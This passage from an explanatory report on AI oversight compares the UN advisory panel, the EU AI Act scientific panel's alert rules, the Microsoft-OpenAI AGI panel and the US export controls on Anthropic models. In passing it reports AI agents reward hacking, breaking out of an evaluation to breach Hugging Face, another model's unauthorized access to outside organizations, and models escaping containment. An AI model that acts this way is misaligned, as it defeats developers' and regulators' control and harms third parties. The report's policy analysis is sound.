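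Even if that is true, the panel could have reported the unreliable estimates and labeled them as such. The Forecasting Research Institute had published several, whose medians were far apart. Using the IPCC's terms, the panel could have said that evidence was limited and agreement was low, so its confidence was very low.

### A misaligned model or a careless company?

Tucker and colleagues object most strongly to the brief's framing of the incident, arguing that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about AI. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules, harmful shortcuts become the logical route. They would rather ask who built and deployed the system, and what incentives those people had to take security seriously.

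OpenAI's account gives this argument some support, since people at the company saw the warning signs in May and let the evaluation run. But the two explanations are more compatible than the critics suggest. The brief discusses reward hacking as a source of misalignment. In reward hacking, an agent exploits a difference between what its training rewards and what its developers wanted. The critics describe much the same process and blame the company for it. The panel's three conditions also include the environment, which OpenAI controlled.

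The critics make a stronger case against some of the brief's language. The panel explains that it uses words like "goal" and "cheat" only as shorthand for observable behavior, which it attributes to "deliberate corporate choices". Yet it also writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward in order to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that the text a model produces while working reflects its training data and its input, and that readers shouldn't treat it as evidence of intentions. A more neutral description of what the agents did would have been just as informative, and more skeptics could have accepted it.

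Critics also question the choice of subject. In July, the panel named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects for briefs, though it said it would respond to pressing issues as they arose. It then started with loss of control, and critics who already thought it favored catastrophic risk saw this as more evidence. The breach was an obvious candidate for an urgent brief, but the panel could have avoided some suspicion by publishing its criteria for choosing subjects beforehand.

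The practical disagreement is about what to do next. Tucker and colleagues argue that holding companies liable for misconduct is already enough reason to act, and doesn't depend on contested claims about catastrophe. The panel accepts that liability can place some costs on those responsible, but sees difficult questions about what caused the harm, what counts as reasonable care, and how to handle losses too large for one company to pay. Constantin reports that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames, so other existing law may also have gaps.

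OpenAI could help narrow the dispute over causes by recreating the evaluation in a properly isolated copy of the original systems. In one version, the same agents would have a legitimate way to complete their tasks and clear rules against leaving the test. In another, agents with different training would face the original conditions. If the break-ins stopped only in the first version, that would support the critics' emphasis on the environment, and if they stopped only in the second, that would support the panel's concern about training. Both sides could write down their predictions first. However, neither the critics nor the UN panel can require OpenAI to run the experiment.

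## Panels and officials whose finding triggers a decision

The UN panel can only advise, but a law or contract can oblige somebody to respond to what experts find. The experts then don't have to persuade anyone to pay attention. They do have to follow formal rules about votes and evidence, and anyone who stands to lose from their finding has a reason to fight it. The European Union has given 60 experts such a role, and OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed to let a panel verify whether OpenAI had built AGI. In June 2026, US officials got two models withdrawn without any panel.

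### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, provides for a panel of independent experts to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The Commission chooses up to 60 members from people who answer a public call, and they serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and none of those countries can have more than three members.

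During their term, panel members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare anything that might reasonably look like a conflict of interest, including relevant facts about close relatives. The panel's secretariat publishes these declarations. Critics of the UN panel have asked it to be more open in this way.

Former employees of AI developers can join the EU panel. One member, Miles Brundage, who made the bet with Gary Marcus, used to work at OpenAI. Banning former employees would remove a source of bias, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how companies test their models in practice. The European Commission's list of members also includes Yoshua Bengio, so the EU panel isn't fully independent of the UN panel or the *International AI Safety Report*.

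The Commission took almost two years to set up the panel after the AI Act was adopted in June 2024. According to Bertuzzi (2025), the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, during the year before it gained full powers to investigate companies. But it didn't appoint the members until June 1, 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for ten of those twelve months.

### From a suspicion to an alert

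A qualified alert is a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. Article 68 of the Act makes the panel responsible for issuing alerts, and Article 90 allows one when the panel has reason to suspect either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can designate other models based on evidence such as their number of users.

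Anyone with the training records can quickly check the number of operations, but that number measures the size of the training run, not what the model can do. The leading models probably passed 10^25 operations long ago, so an alert on this ground would be most useful when a model trained with fewer operations proved unexpectedly capable. The alert could lead the Commission to apply the Act's stricter rules on risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity to that model.

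An alert about a concrete risk is closer to a judgment about a capability threshold. "Reason to suspect" is a much lower standard than proof, and meeting it is rather like failing to rule the risk out. Two members who disagree widely about the probability of danger might therefore both vote for an alert. But the Act doesn't specify a test or a passing score, so they could also disagree about how probable the danger must be to justify suspicion.

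| Step | What it requires | Time limit in the 2025 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The panel asks for a company's confidential information | One member, acting as rapporteur, with the backing of a third of the panel (20 of 60) | The AI Office answers within two weeks |
| The panel issues an alert | A simple majority of all members (31 of 60) | None |
| The AI Office responds to the alert | A decision to use its powers or close the alert | Two weeks from receiving the complete alert |
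| The Commission investigates | A decision by the Commission | None |

Because an alert needs a majority of all the members, not voting has the same effect as voting no. If 15 members are unavailable, 31 of the other 45 have to agree, which is 69%. The panel can make a majority easier to reach by adopting a silence procedure, which normally counts people as agreeing if they don't object by a deadline. That would also let it issue an alert without waiting for a meeting.

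If the AI Office grants a request for a company's information, confidentiality rules allow only the rapporteur and two contributors to see it. An alert based on that information would therefore need at least 28 votes from members who had to rely on their three colleagues' account of it. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it makes the choice of those three people very important. The Commission usually makes that choice in consultation with the panel's chair.

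The AI Office's two-week deadline doesn't start until the alert is complete, so the office can extend it by asking for more information. Before acting, it has to inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then demand documents from the company, evaluate the model or request changes, and it can appoint panel members to do the evaluation.

Under Article 90, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "may" use these powers after an alert. The panel can therefore force the AI Office to decide, but it can't control what the office decides. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses a request for information, but not when it closes an alert. That seems the wrong way round, because a closed alert means officials have declined to act on a warning from most of their own scientific advisers.

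### No known alert so far

The panel doesn't appear to have issued an alert yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to late November 2026 and doesn't mention one. But an alert might not become public immediately, because the regulation doesn't specifically list alerts among the documents the secretariat must publish.

The panel has worked less formally on the incidents of summer 2026, which included OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it first used them that month, to demand information from leading developers. On October 9, the panel held a special meeting about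 loss of control. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

These requests show why legal powers are useful. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. The UN panel, which can't demand anything, had to work from public accounts.

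But the legal process has been slow. The special meeting took place 80 days after OpenAI disclosed its breach, while the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief within 62 days. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. More than four months after the disclosure, the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

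An alert would probably have made little difference here, because the AI Office already knew about the breaches. The procedure will matter more if panel members notice a danger that officials have missed, or if a company insists that its model is far below a threshold and most of the panel disagrees.

### The panel that was to verify AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft wanted experts to decide when AGI had arrived. Since 2019, Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI in return for rights to technology developed before AGI. OpenAI's public definition of AGI, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, was too vague to determine which technology those rights covered.

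*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the two companies' attempts to settle how they would decide that AGI had been achieved. Under a 2023 agreement, later reported by The Information, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test is easier to judge than a philosophical definition of AGI, but it measures commercial success, and a company could make $100 billion from a popular product that falls well short of AGI.

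In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. TechRadar pointed out that the announcement described the panel in a single sentence. The companies didn't name any members or say who would choose them, what test they would apply or how long they could take. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but it still wasn't public.

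A lot of money depended on this panel's finding. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the deal valued Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner, which limited how much Microsoft could lose. TBPN Digest (2025) adds that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

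*OpenAI has an AGI problem* argues that OpenAI had an incentive to announce AGI as soon as possible, while Microsoft had an incentive to slow the process down. Under the new arrangement, OpenAI could no longer settle the matter alone, but the panel could only verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made. If OpenAI built AGI and kept quiet, perhaps to avoid attention from governments, the agreement as announced gave nobody else a way to start the process.

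Six months later, on April 27, 2026, the companies changed the terms again:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever progress the technology makes |

Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and says The Verge concluded the same. The companies haven't said so, but the reading is reasonable because the payments no longer depend on technical progress. There is no sign that the panel ever considered a case. It would have faced an interesting one in September, when Jensen Huang said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI, although his opinion wouldn't have counted as a declaration by OpenAI.

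The companies replaced a question for experts with calendar dates. That was probably sensible for them, because nobody can hire experts to dispute whether a date has arrived. But a government that wants stronger safeguards on dangerous models can't do the same, because it might restrict harmless models or act years after a dangerous one had come out.

### How the United States acted without a panel

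On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. The government had never before applied export controls in this way to AI models and access to them.

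Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered only people who weren't US nationals, but Anthropic presumably had no reliable way to check every user's nationality. Neither side had to wait for experts to agree on what the models could do. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and hadn't needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

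On June 30 the government dropped the license requirement almost as abruptly, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. The episode took 19 days. If the EU panel spent a week drafting an alert and the AI Office then used its full two weeks to respond, 21 days would pass before the Commission began to investigate.

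The public learned very little about why the government imposed the controls or why it later lifted them. When Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined the order, the government hadn't published it, and Anthropic could say only that it cited "national security authorities". Even after the government withdrew the controls, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes had satisfied officials.

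The government's main arrangement for new models is also opaque. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare called the framework a licensing system in practice. Participation is voluntary, but developers have seen what can happen to a model that worries the government.

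Outsiders who can't see the threshold don't know how often officials restrict harmless models, so they can't tell how strongly a restriction indicates that a model is dangerous. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and then officials restrict it. If officials restrict 80% of dangerous models and only 10% of harmless ones, the observer should raise the estimate to 67%. If they restrict 80% of dangerous models but also half of harmless ones, perhaps because they are very cautious or have other reasons for acting, the estimate should rise only to 29%.

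Other developers don't know whether officials will treat their next model the same way. One may hold back a harmless model, while another may release a model as worrying as the one officials restricted. Nobody outside the government can check whether the June order was a justified precaution or a false alarm, so nobody can use it to improve the next decision.

Officials may have good reasons for some of this secrecy. If they published the exact tests, attackers might learn which weaknesses to exploit, and companies could train their models to pass. But officials could state the kind of capability that worries them, and roughly how strong the evidence must be, without revealing any test questions. They could also let a few outside experts with security clearance see the rest, much as the EU lets three panel members read a company's confidential documents.

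### Would binding panels be better?

People who favor binding panels can point out that advisory ones cannot make anybody respond. Governments and companies can ignore the UN panel's briefs, but when the EU panel issues an alert, a named office has to respond within two weeks of receiving everything it needs. Companies also have good reason to take the possible consequences seriously, since the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales, which is $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion.

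The same stakes make a panel worth lobbying. Suppose an early verdict on AGI would have saved OpenAI $5 billion in payments. Raising the chance of that verdict by one percentage point would have been worth $50 million to OpenAI, and lowering it by the same amount would have been worth about as much to Microsoft. Without bribing anyone, either company could have paid for favorable studies or argued for months about who was qualified to sit on the panel. Public declarations of interest help with members' conflicts of interest, but they don't stop companies from trying to shape the evidence members read.

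Companies can also go to court, where the dispute may have little to do with AI's abilities. The AI Act exempts research, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think it therefore doesn't cover the tests that led to the summer's breaches. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Even if all 60 members of the panel agreed about what the agents did, their agreement would not help answer this legal question. A legislature can reduce the problem by stating in advance whether a threshold applies to models that a company uses only internally.

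Experts may also become more cautious when their finding has consequences. The regulation requires a majority for an alert, citing its possible implications for the company, but only a third of the members for a request for information. A little extra caution can make a big difference to a majority vote. If each of the 60 members independently has a 55% chance of supporting an alert, it will pass about 74% of the time. If worry about being wrong lowers that chance to 45%, it will pass only about 18% of the time. With the same 45% chance of support from each member, a request for information would still get its 20 votes about 97% of the time.

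Real members influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, a panel should probably have a milder option than an alert, so that members who are worried but unsure don't have to choose between a serious accusation and silence. The EU panel's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic served roughly this purpose. But members may keep asking for more information because asking is never embarrassing, even when they already know enough to issue an alert.

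A government could also combine an official's speed with a panel's openness. The law might let an official restrict a model for 30 days on suspicion alone, and require a panel to publish within that time which capability it suspects and how strong the evidence is. The restriction would end after the 30 days unless a majority of the panel voted to extend it. The company would lose a month at most if the official was wrong, and other developers would learn what had prompted the restriction.

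The hardest part of such a law would be deciding what happens when the panel is split. Suppose 15 of its 60 members don't vote and the other 45 divide almost evenly. Neither side will have the 31 votes it needs, so the restriction will end if the law requires a majority to extend it, and continue if the law requires a majority to lift it. Legislators therefore decide many of the closest cases when they choose between these rules, before any expert has seen the model.
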